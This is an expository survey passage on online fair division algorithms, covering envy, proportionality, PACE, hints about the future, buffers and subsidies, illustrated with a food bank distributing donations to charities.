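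The permitted imbalance grows more slowly than the number of goods, so with more goods both agents' values fall towards 55% of what they could have had. Replacing 0.1 with a smaller number brings this limit closer to one half. For n agents, the sequence has n stretches, each containing one agent's favourites, and the limit approaches 1/n. An oblivious adversary can prepare n versions of the sequence, in which the goods become worthless after one stretch, two stretches and so on. The versions are identical until the valuable goods stop, so the algorithm has to divide every stretch almost evenly.

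Fairness and efficiency conflict only over a long horizon. With 10,000 goods and an envy limit of 100, the allocator could give 3,000 of the first 5,000 goods to agent 1 and everything else to agent 2. That allocation is Pareto efficient and can stay within the limit throughout.

### When the allocator knows the odds

Allocations can be both fair and efficient if values are random and the allocator knows enough about their distribution. In the simplest case, where all values are independent draws from one distribution, the allocator gives each good to the agent who values it most, breaking ties at random. If only one value is possible, the allocator gives the goods out in rotation instead, which is EF1. Both rules are always Pareto efficient.

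With more than one possible value, each agent tends to end up preferring her own bundle. If two agents' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then after T goods each agent values her own bundle more than the other's by T/6 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.55√T. After 100 goods, the chance that either agent envies the other is about 0.3%. In general, for any δ above zero, the allocation is envy-free with probability at least 1 − δ once T is large enough. How large T must be depends on the distribution, which must not change with T. Halpern and colleagues point out that the model also leaves out some natural hard cases, such as a single good that everyone values more than all the others together.

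If agents' distributions differ, giving each good to whoever values it most may give everything to the agent with generally higher values. Giving it to the agent for whom its value is highest relative to her own usual range fixes the unfairness but wastes value. Suppose agent 1's values range evenly from 0 to 1 and agent 2's from 0.49 to 0.51. A good worth 0.95 to agent 1 and 0.5096 to agent 2 goes to agent 2, because it is in the top 2% for her and only the top 5% for agent 1. Agent 1 gets some goods worth about 0.05 to her and 0.49 to agent 2. Both agents would be better off if agent 1 traded two of these for the first good.

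For independent values, Bai and Gölz multiply each agent's values by a fixed weight and give each good to the agent with the highest weighted value. They choose the weights so that each of the n agents has the highest weighted value with probability 1/n. As *Truthful Fair Division under Stochastic Valuations* (2026) recounts, under certain regularity conditions the resulting allocation is Pareto efficient and envy-free with high probability when there are many goods.

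Benadè and colleagues also allow correlated values, such as when a cold spell makes blankets more valuable to every charity. Each good belongs to one of a fixed number of types, and its type does not depend on earlier goods. The allocator knows how likely each type is and how much each agent values it, but does not need to know T.

Suppose 80% of goods are common, worth 1 to agent 1 and 0.4 to agent 2, and 20% are rare, worth 0.5 to agent 1 and 0.8 to agent 2. The allocator first finds the division that would maximize Nash welfare if each type of good were divisible. In that division, agent 2 gets all the rare goods and a quarter of the common ones. The allocator therefore gives each common good that arrives to agent 2 with probability 1/4.

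Every possible outcome is Pareto efficient. If we multiply agent 2's values by 2.5, the agents value common goods equally, and agent 2 values rare goods more. Every good goes to an agent with the highest weighted value for it, so no other allocation has a higher weighted total. Making one agent better off without making the other worse off would raise that total, so it is impossible.

Fairness is less certain. Agent 2 values the two shares in the imaginary division equally, so she ends up envious about half the time, by chance. Benadè and colleagues show that, for any pair of agents, envy is at most 2√(T log T) with probability at least 1 − 4/T².

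Giving agent 2 30% of the common goods instead of 25% improves on this. She then values her own share more than agent 1's by an average of 0.032 per good, and agent 1 still prefers her own share. The chance that agent 2 envies agent 1 falls to about 2% after 1,000 goods and below one in a billion after 10,000. The outcome is still Pareto efficient because the same weights justify both divisions.

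Such a lead is impossible between agents with identical values. Benadè and colleagues prove that an efficient division always exists in which each agent strictly prefers her share to anyone else's, except within groups whose members have the same share and value its goods identically up to scale. When a good goes to a group, the member with the least valuable bundle gets it. For each pair of agents, either the final allocation then satisfies EF1 or, once T is large enough, the first agent does not envy the second with probability at least 1 − δ. No algorithm can guarantee either of these alone for every distribution.

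### PACE

A food bank seldom knows the probability of every kind of donation. PACE, short for "Pacing According to Current Estimated utility", needs no such knowledge and no horizon. Yang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Online Fair Allocation with Best-of-Many-Worlds Guarantees*, study a version that gives each good to the agent with the highest ratio

v_i / U_i,

where v_i is her value for the new good and U_i is her value for everything she has received. An agent who has nothing of value takes priority for any good she wants, and ties go to the lower-numbered agent. With equal entitlements, this is the greedy rule for Nash welfare, because the chosen agent's value rises by the largest proportion.

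When every good is worth 1 to agent 1 and 1/2 to agent 2, PACE alternates between them. In the example with common and rare goods, it approaches the division with the highest Nash welfare without knowing the probabilities. In the long run, almost all of agent 1's goods are common, and she gets another only if agent 2 does not envy her. This avoids the large fluctuations of the lottery.

On the million-good sequence from the worst-case proof, PACE splits the first half evenly and gives all of the second half to agent 2. The result is Pareto efficient, but agent 1 values her own bundle at 250,000 and agent 2's at 300,000. Her envy is 50,000, or 5% of the number of goods, and this percentage stays the same however many goods arrive.

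PACE can do much worse if values grow without limit. *Greedy-Based Online Fair Allocation with Adversarial Input* (Yang, Liao and Kroer, 2023) gives an example in which agent 1 values every good at 1, while each good is worth more than twice as much to agent 2 as the one before. Agent 1 gets the first good. Each later good is worth more to agent 2 than everything she already has, so she gets all of them.

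The worst-case guarantees therefore assume that each agent's smallest non-zero value is at least a fraction ε of her largest. This excludes the adversary that Neoh and Teh used to show that no fraction of PROP1 can be guaranteed. As the agents' total values grow, PACE ensures that no agent values another's bundle at more than about 1 + 2 log(1/ε) times her own, which is the best possible bound for PACE.

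The derivation of the bound scales each agent's largest value to 1. The worst case is when agent 2 receives all her goods first, for a total value of U to her. Agent 1 then gets a good she values at v only if agent 2 values it at no more than vU/U₁, where U₁ is the value agent 1 has already received. The assumption also caps agent 2's value for that good at v/ε.

1. Until U₁ reaches εU, the second limit is the tighter one. Agent 2 can value these goods at up to εU/ε = U in total.
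2. From εU to U/ε, the first limit applies. Adding up U/U₁ over this range gives 2U log(1/ε).
3. Beyond U/ε, a good that agent 1 gets would have to be worth less than ε to agent 2, so it is worth nothing to her.

The total is U(1 + 2 log(1/ε)). The table also shows what this means for proportionality with ten agents.

| Smallest value / largest value | Another's bundle, as a multiple of one's own | Guaranteed part of the proportional share |
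|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1/2 | 2.4 | 44% |
| 1/5 | 4.2 | 26% |
| 1/10 | 5.6 | 19% |
| 1/100 | 10.2 | 11% |

If charities score crates from 1 to 5, each eventually gets at least about a quarter of its proportional share.

The bound on Nash welfare is weaker. The best possible Nash welfare in hindsight can be up to n(1 + 2 log(1/ε)) times what PACE achieves. Dividing every good equally, where possible, would guarantee a factor of n, so the case for PACE depends on how it performs on less adversarial sequences.

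No online algorithm can guarantee a factor below (n!)^(1/n), or about 4.5 for ten agents, even when all values are 0 or 1. The adversary sends goods in phases, each much longer than all the earlier ones together. Active agents value every good at 1, and after each phase the active agent with the least drops out, valuing all later goods at 0. With ten agents, the first to drop out has at most a tenth of the first phase, although she could have had all of it. The second has at most about a ninth of the second phase, and so on. The geometric mean of the resulting factors, 10, 9, …, 1, is about 4.5. PACE matches this limit when all values are 0 or 1.

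For large n, the limit is close to n/e. *Water-Filling is Universally Minimax Optimal* (2026) obtains the same order for water-filling, which gives each divisible supply to the least-served agents who can use it. The paper also proves that randomising cannot improve on this, even against an oblivious adversary.

### Random arrivals without known odds

If each good's values are an independent draw from an unknown distribution, PACE does far better. Yang, Liao and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of agents and ignoring logarithmic factors, its expected envy and shortfall in Nash welfare are both of order √t after t goods, so both become negligible relative to the number of goods. Similar bounds hold if donations follow a repeating pattern, such as a weekly one, but the bounds grow with the length of the pattern.

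Yang, Kumar and Kroer (2026), in *Online Generalized-Mean Welfare Maximization*, sharpen the efficiency result by showing that the greedy rule's average shortfall in Nash welfare per good is of order 1/T, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the total shortfall hardly grows. This nearly matches the best earlier result, which required knowing the distribution. The theorem also covers other ways of averaging the agents' values, from nearly the plain sum to measures that give much more weight to the worst-off. If the distribution can change arbitrarily from round to round, no algorithm can make the average shortfall shrink to zero without further information.

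All these rules assume that every agent's value for a good is known before the good is allocated. Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Online Fair Division with Bandit Learning*, consider an allocator that must learn the agents' average values for a fixed list of types of good while allocating. With suitably scaled values, it can, with high probability, keep the allocation proportional in expectation while losing order √T of the total value, ignoring logarithmic factors. The previous best loss was of order T^(2/3).

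Random order can help even if an adversary chooses the goods. *Online Algorithms for the Santa Claus Problem* (2022) studies how to make the bundle of the worst-off of n agents as valuable as possible. If the adversary also chooses the order, no algorithm can guarantee more than 1/n of the best possible value. If the order is random and no good is worth more than 1, an algorithm can get within a fraction ε of the best value, provided that this value is at least of order log n/ε². For ten charities and ε = 0.1, log n/ε² is about 230, so the worst-off charity would need goods worth a few hundred of the most valuable crates, depending on the constant.

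## How much do hints about the future, short delays or restricted values help?

A food bank that cannot forecast every donation may still know, for example, the size of the largest delivery it will get this month. Against an adaptive adversary, one such number per charity is enough to guarantee a constant fraction of PROP1, which is impossible without these numbers. The table lists three hints from weakest to strongest, assuming that they are exact and that only the final allocation has to be fair.

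| What the allocator knows about each agent | PROP1 | Envy | Maximin share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no fixed fraction | no fraction of EF1 | no fraction |
| Her largest value for any good | 19/30 | no fraction of EF1 | no fraction |
| Her total value for all goods | full | EF1 for two agents, no fraction of it for more | 1/2 for two agents, no fraction for more |
| The list of her values, without their order | full | EFX for two agents, no fraction of it for more | about 3/4 |

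### One number per agent

Choo and colleagues proposed the weakest hint, each agent's largest value for a single good, because it is easier to estimate than the agent's total value. They used it to guarantee 1/n of PROP1. Du and Sun raised the guarantee to 1/2. Neoh and Teh then raised it to 19/30, or about 0.63, for any number of agents and without knowing in advance how many goods will arrive.

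The hint lets the allocator divide each agent's values by her largest one from the start, so the adversary can no longer wipe out her surplus with a good worth far more to her than any earlier good.

The allocator can also count that largest good in advance. If the agent receives it, it is part of her bundle, and if she doesn't, PROP1 lets her add it. Her slack is therefore

s = 1 + (value of the other goods she holds) − ρ · (1 + value of the other goods so far),

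where each 1 stands for the first good that reaches her largest value. If s is positive after the last good, she has at least ρn of PROP1. Missing a good worth z lowers s by ρz, and receiving it raises s by (1 − ρ)z.

One rule that achieves 1/2 sets ρ = 1/(2n) and allocates each good so that the sum of 1/s over all agents is as low as possible, where s is an agent's slack. Suppose two agents both value the first two goods at 1, and ties go to agent 1. After the first good, both slacks are 0.75. After the second, agent 1's slack is 1.5 and agent 2's is 0.5. Agent 1 values a third good at 0.8. If agent 2 values it at 0.1, she gets it, because the sum is then 2.51, compared with 2.58 if agent 1 gets it. If she values it at only 0.05, agent 1 gets it.

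The proof compares this choice with a lottery in which each agent gets the good with probability ρ(1 + (1 − ρ)z/s), which keeps the reciprocal of her slack the same on average. The sum of these reciprocals starts at n/(1 − ρ). While it is no higher than that, the probabilities add up to at most ρn + ρn = 1, so the lottery is possible. Choosing the best recipient makes the sum at most its average under the lottery, so it never exceeds its starting value. Each agent's slack is therefore always at least (1 − ρ)/n, and it can't run out because missing one good reduces it by at most ρ.

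If at most κ agents want any one good, the same argument works with ρ = 1/(n + κ) and guarantees n/(n + κ) of PROP1. With ten charities and at most two wanting each good, the guarantee is about 0.83 of PROP1.

Neoh and Teh raise the guarantee from 1/2 to 19/30 by replacing the reciprocal with a curve that bends less sharply. When an agent's slack s is near 1, missing a small good raises 1/s twice as fast, per unit of slack, as receiving a whole good lowers it. For a logarithm, the ratio is only about 1.44. Their curve is logarithmic around the starting point but still rises like the reciprocal near zero, which keeps slacks from running out. They then show that each good can go to an agent whose gain covers the combined losses of the others.

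If the allocator also knows the horizon T, it can achieve the same fraction of PROP1 with low envy. Adding the exponential envy penalties as a second potential gave a fraction of order 1/log n. Neoh and Teh instead multiply each penalty for i's envy towards j by 1 plus j's term in the PROP1 potential. Giving j a good raises the others' envy towards her but lowers her own term, and the multiplication lets one change offset the other. The allocation then reaches 19/30 of PROP1 with envy of order √(T log n / n), in units of each agent's largest value, once T ≥ n log n. However, the constant in the envy bound is so large that, for ten agents, the bound is weaker than the trivial limit of one unit per good until more than a trillion goods have arrived. For realistic numbers of goods, adding the penalties therefore gives a more useful envy bound, though a smaller fraction of PROP1.

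### Each agent's total value

An algorithm that knows in advance only each agent's largest value for any single good cannot guarantee any fraction of EF1 or the maximin share. If there are only two agents, knowing each agent's total value for all the goods makes such a guarantee possible. In *Online Fair Division with Additional Information*, Neoh, Peters and Teh present an algorithm that stops giving an agent goods as soon as her final bundle is sure to be fair.

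Before allocating each good, the algorithm computes a score for every agent. The score is the value of her bundle plus (n − 1)/n times the value of the best good outside it, which may be the new good. An agent is satisfied if her score is at least 1/n of her total. The algorithm then gives the good to the unsatisfied agent who values it most.

In the table, two agents each have a total of 20, so they need a score of 10.

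| Good | Value to agents 1 / 2 | Scores of agents 1 / 2 | Recipient | Own bundle's value to agents 1 / 2 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 / 5 | 3 / 2.5 | agent 1 | 6 / 0 |
| 2 | 3 / 4 | 7.5 / 2.5 | agent 2 | 6 / 4 |
| 3 | 2 / 1 | 7.5 / 6.5 | agent 1 | 8 / 4 |
| 4 | 4 / 3 | 10 / 6.5 | agent 2 | 8 / 7 |
| 5 | 5 / 7 | 10.5 / 10.5 | either | 13 / 7 if agent 1 gets it |

Agent 1 values good 4 more than agent 2 does, but she is already satisfied. If agent 1 also gets good 5, agent 2 values her own bundle at 7 and agent 1's at 13. Without good 5, agent 1's bundle is worth 6 to agent 2, which is less than 7, so the allocation is EF1.

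For two agents, the score is an exact test for EF1. If the value of an agent's bundle plus half the value of a good she missed is at least half her total value, then the other agent's bundle without that good is worth no more to her than her own. Because her total is fixed, this remains true whatever arrives later.

Both agents also pass the test in the end. Suppose agent 2 never does, and let g be the last good agent 1 received. Agent 1 had not passed when g arrived, so her earlier goods were worth less to her than half the total minus half the value of g. Agent 2 valued those goods no more than agent 1 did, and the same holds for g, so the earlier goods were also worth less to agent 2 than half the total minus half the value of g. Agent 2's own bundle is below that amount too, because she failed the test. Agent 1's earlier goods, agent 2's bundle and g are therefore worth less to agent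 2 than her total, which is a contradiction because together they are all the goods. With more agents, a similar argument shows that everyone reaches PROP1.

With three agents, knowing each agent's total value in advance is not enough to guarantee EF1. Suppose each agent's total is 3,000. Good 1 is worth 1 to everyone and goes to agent 1, and good 2 is worth 1,000 to agent 1 and 0.1 to the others. If agent 2 gets good 2, two more goods arrive. The first is worth 1,001 to agent 1 and 1 to the others, and the second is worth whatever remains of each agent's total. Agent 3 must get one of them, or she would have nothing while someone else held two goods. If agent 2 gets the other, agent 1's bundle is worth 1 to her, while agent 2's is still worth about 1,000 to her after one good is removed. In every other case, agent 2 has only a good worth 0.1 to him, while another agent's bundle is still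 worth at least 1 to him after one good is removed. A similar argument rules out EF1 if agent 1 gets good 2. Knowing the totals doesn't help because the adversary can choose the earlier values freely and use one large final good to make up the difference.

Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-agent Online Scheduling*, had found the same divide for the maximin share. If each agent's total value is known in advance, an algorithm can guarantee two agents half of their maximin shares, which is the best possible, but it cannot guarantee any positive fraction to three or more. Their algorithm for two agents does not ensure PROP1. Suppose both agents value the first of six goods at just under 4, the second at almost nothing, and the other four at 3 each, for a total of 16. The algorithm can give the first two goods to agent 1 and the rest to agent 2. Even with another good worth 3, agent 1 would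 have only 7, less than her proportional share of 8. The newer algorithm avoids this, and it also matches the older guarantee because EF1 implies half the maximin share for two agents.

Even with two agents whose total values for the goods are known in advance, no algorithm can guarantee EFX. If the agents have identical values, an algorithm can guarantee a fraction of EFX, at best (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62.

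### All the values, but not their order

Suppose the food bank knows each charity's list of future values, but not which crate has which value or when it will come. Neoh, Peters and Teh show that the food bank can then match any offline guarantee that depends only on a charity's own values and the number of charities. For example, it can guarantee each charity a fraction 3/4 + 3/3836 of its maximin share, which was the best known offline guarantee when they wrote. Any better offline fraction would also carry over.

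Like Cookson and colleagues' method for daily batches, their method starts with imaginary goods that all agents rank in the same order. A fair allocation of these goods sets the order in which agents pick. When a real good arrives, the allocator simulates the picks over this good and the values still on each agent's list, again sorted from best to worst. The agent who picks the real good in the simulation receives it and uses up that turn.

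For example, agent 1's list is 5, 3, 2 and agent 2's is 6, 3, 1. Their maximin shares are 5 and 4. Giving the best imaginary good to agent 1 and the other two to agent 2 meets both shares, so the picking order is 1, 2, 2. The first real good is worth 2 to agent 1 and 6 to agent 2. In the simulation, agent 1 picks a future good worth 5 and agent 2 picks the real one, so agent 2 receives it. The next good is worth 3 to both. Agent 1 again picks the future good worth 5, so agent 2 gets this good too. The last good is worth 5 to agent 1, who gets it. Agent 2 ends up with goods worth 9 to her, far above her share of 4.

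As with daily batches, each agent gets a bundle she values at least as much as her bundle in the imaginary allocation. The other agents' bundles may also be worth more to her than in that allocation, so the method does not limit envy in general. It can guarantee EFX when there are only two agents, because any value one agent gains, by her own valuation, is taken from the other's bundle. No method can guarantee any fraction of EFX for three or more agents.

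### When the hints are wrong

The algorithms that use totals or lists assume that this information is exact. If an agent's total is given as 20 but goods worth 40 to her arrive, she may be counted as satisfied while holding far too little.

Errors matter less in hints about the largest value. Suppose the true largest value is between 1 − ε times the hint and the hint itself. The allocator runs the same rule, but treats the first good worth at least 1 − ε times the hint as if it were worth the full hint. Neoh and Teh show that the guarantee becomes 19n(1 − ε)/(30n − 19ε) of PROP1. For ten agents, it falls from 0.63 to 0.51 if hints can be 25% too high, and to 0.33 if they can be twice the true value. Hints that may be too low must first be scaled up. If they are within 20% of the truth in either direction, dividing them by 0.8 leaves them at most 50% too high, and the guarantee for ten agents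 is 0.43.

Melissourgos and Protopapas study forecasts of every good's value in *Online EFX Allocations with Predictions* (2025). They measure error by how much of the predicted value is assigned to the wrong goods. For two agents with identical values, their algorithm computes an EFX allocation of the predicted goods, then compares each real good with its forecast before deciding who gets it. The analysis covers targets between 0.62 and 1 of EFX, and higher targets need more accurate forecasts. Two agents can reach 0.62 when only the exact total value is known, so a detailed forecast helps only if it is accurate.

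### Holding a few goods back

Seeing the next few goods is of limited use if each good must still be allocated when it arrives. *Online Fair Division Meets Reordering Buffers* proves that if a good can have k possible values, seeing the next k − 3 goods does not guarantee any fixed fraction of EF1 after every round, even for two agents. A buffer helps much more. It lets the allocator hold a limited number of goods for any length of time, and the allocator must allocate one only when the buffer is full.

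If each agent uses at most k different values, a buffer of (n − 1)k goods is enough to keep the allocation EF1 after every round, however many goods arrive. For charities that score crates from 1 to 5, the buffer holds five crates if there are two charities and 45 if there are ten. Until the final goods leave the buffer, there is also no envy after every n allocations. An allocator who can release several goods together can avoid envy at every step except the last, when the allocation is EF1.

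When the buffer is full and another good arrives, the method tries to give each agent a different good from among her favourites. If it can, nobody envies anyone, because each agent likes her new good at least as much as any other agent's. If too many agents want the same few goods, the method sets those goods aside and tries again with the rest.

Suppose two charities score crates from 1 to 3, and four crates are available. Charity 1 scores them 3, 2, 1 and 1, and charity 2 scores them 3, 2, 2 and 1. Both want the first crate most, so it stays in the store. Of the other three, charity 1 prefers the second, and charity 2 values the second and third equally, so charity 1 gets the second and charity 2 gets the third.

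With two agents, the search fails only if both have the same single favourite. Setting that good aside lowers the best remaining value for each agent by at least one level. There are only k levels, so the method must find a suitable pair among k + 1 goods. The proof for more agents uses the fact that whenever the method sets goods aside, the number of agents who lose all their favourites exceeds the number of goods set aside.

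The buffer limits how many goods wait at once but not how long each one waits. At a food bank, a crate that everyone wants may stay in storage until a similar one arrives or donations end, so the buffer suits tinned food better than perishable food such as yoghurt. Choi and Li's method limits how long each good waits, but any number can be waiting at once.

The buffer size is the best possible if several goods can leave together and there must be no envy at any step. With one place fewer, an adversary can keep n − 1 goods available at each of the k values 1, n, n² and so on. Whatever the allocator releases, some agent misses out on the most valuable kind, and less valuable goods cannot make up for it. At least half of the releases then leave envy. The bounds for EF1 with single releases are far apart. For two agents, a buffer of about √(k/6) is too small to guarantee any fixed fraction of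 EF1, while a buffer of k is enough. With 100 different values, the buffer must hold more than 4 goods, and 100 is enough.

### Only two possible values

Restricting the values can help even when goods must be allocated immediately and without information about the future. If all values are 0 or 1, Balanced Like keeps the allocation EF1 after every round. Wang and Wei guarantee both EF1 and the full maximin share when all agents but one have identical 0/1 values and the remaining agent has two values of her own. With three values, however, no deterministic rule can guarantee any fixed positive fraction of EF1 after every round. If goods can be worth 1, √c or c, the guarantee can be at most 1/√c of EF1, and c can be arbitrarily large.

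In *Online Fair Division for Personalized 2-Value Instances*, Amanatidis, Lolos and colleagues (2025) study agents who each value every good at either a high or a low amount, where the two amounts can differ between agents. They prove that no deterministic rule can guarantee better than a 1/2-approximation of EF1 at every round. Their example has two agents, who both value goods at 1 or 5.

1. Good 1 is worth 1 to both and goes to agent 1. Good 2 is worth 5 to agent 1 and 1 to agent 2, who must get it or have nothing.
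2. Good 3 is worth 1 to both. If agent 1 gets it, a good worth 5 to both follows. Giving that good to agent 1 leaves agent 2 with 1 against 2 after a removal, and giving it to agent 2 leaves agent 1 with 2 against 5.
3. If agent 2 gets good 3 instead, the next good is worth 1 to agent 1 and 5 to agent 2. Giving it to agent 2 leaves agent 1 with 1 against 2. If agent 1 gets it, a last good worth 5 to both leaves whoever misses it with 2 against 6.

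The Deferred-Priority algorithm guarantees each agent 1/(2n − 1) of her maximin share after every round, the best possible for a deterministic rule. It gives every agent one of the first n goods. After that, it uses a counter for each agent that must never reach zero. The counter starts at n, falls by 1 whenever a good she values highly arrives, and rises by 3n − 2 when she receives such a good. If several agents value a good highly, the one with the lowest counter gets it.

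The counters are safe as long as, for every k up to n, at most k agents have a counter of k or less. If three agents had counters of 2 or less, two more goods that all three valued highly would leave one of their counters at zero. Most of the proof shows that the counters stay safe.

The algorithm works in phases so that an agent who sees mostly low-valued goods doesn't wait too long. An agent who receives a good she values highly gets nothing more until the next phase. A phase ends once n goods have gone to agents who value them highly, or n to agents who don't. Each phase therefore has at most 2n − 1 goods, and every agent receives at least one of them. With ten agents, each gets at least one good in every 19, one of the first 10 goods she values highly, and one in every 28 that she values highly after that.

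An agent's guarantee is weakest before she has seen n high-valued goods. After seeing n − 1 high-valued and 2n − 1 low-valued goods, she may hold only one low-valued good. Her maximin share is then 2n − 1 times what she has, because she could have put each high-valued good in its own bundle and all the low-valued ones in the last. Once she has seen n high-valued goods, she is guaranteed a quarter of her maximin share. Even an algorithm given the whole sequence in advance could not guarantee more than 1/n of the maximin share after every round. If n low-valued goods arrive before n − 1 high-valued ones, each agent must get one of the low-valued goods, and at least one agent then gets no high-valued good.

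When each agent has only two possible values for a good, seeing a short way ahead does help. With n agents, an allocator that can see the next n − 1 goods can plan n goods at a time, giving one to each agent, so that the allocation is EF1 after every n rounds and EF2 in between. With two agents, the only difficult pair is one good that both value highly and one that neither values highly. The agents take turns receiving the highly valued good in such pairs, and the allocator can divide every other pair without increasing envy.

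An allocator can apply these methods to other values by rounding each one to high or low. The loss depends on the ratio r between an agent's highest and lowest values. If r is below 2, Amanatidis and colleagues advise using a plain rotation instead. In a rotation, each agent has at least as many goods as any other agent after one good is removed from the other's bundle, so she gets at least 1/r of EF1.

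Fairness is harder to achieve when some agents cannot receive certain goods, as when a charity has no refrigerator. *Online Fair Division under Eligibility Constraints* (Biburger, Megow and Shahkarami, 2026) studies this problem for agents with identical values. It compares what each agent receives with what she would get if every good were split equally among those who could take it. Giving each good to the poorest agent achieves PROP1 when there are no such restrictions, but the best deterministic guarantee with them is a fraction of order 1/log n.

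### Paying to remove envy

If the food bank has money as well as food, it can compensate envious charities. In *Online Fair Division With Subsidy*, Kulkarni, Mehta and colleagues (2025) let the allocator pay agents after all the goods have arrived, so that each agent likes her own bundle and payment at least as much as anyone else's. This is possible exactly when reassigning whole bundles among the agents cannot raise the sum of their values. With additive values, giving each good to the agent who values it most always meets this condition and needs no information about the future.

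The payments can be very large. Suppose ten goods arrive, each worth 1 to agent 1. Agent 2 values the first at 0.0001 less than 1, and this gap doubles with each later good. Each gap is larger than all the earlier ones combined, so if agent 2 ever received a good, swapping the two bundles would raise the sum of values, and no payment could remove the envy. Agent 1 must therefore get everything, and agent 2 needs a payment of about 9.9, almost the value of all the goods. If all the goods were present at the start, two agents would never need a payment above 1.

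In general, for goods worth at most 1, the total payment can reach T(n − 1) online, compared with n − 1 offline. For ten charities and 1,000 crates, that is 9,000 times the value of the best crate instead of 9 times. The total payment stops growing with the number of goods if the values have a simpler structure. Payments of order n² are enough when all values are 0 or 1, and Kulkarni and colleagues also find bounds that don't depend on T for agents with identical values and for agents who each assign only a few different values.

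Payments cannot always remove envy when valuations are not additive. They still can if each agent values only the best good it gets, as with charities that each need just one crate. But for some valuations in which each extra good adds either 0 or 1, depending on what the agent already has, no online rule can keep the allocation in a state where payments could remove envy.
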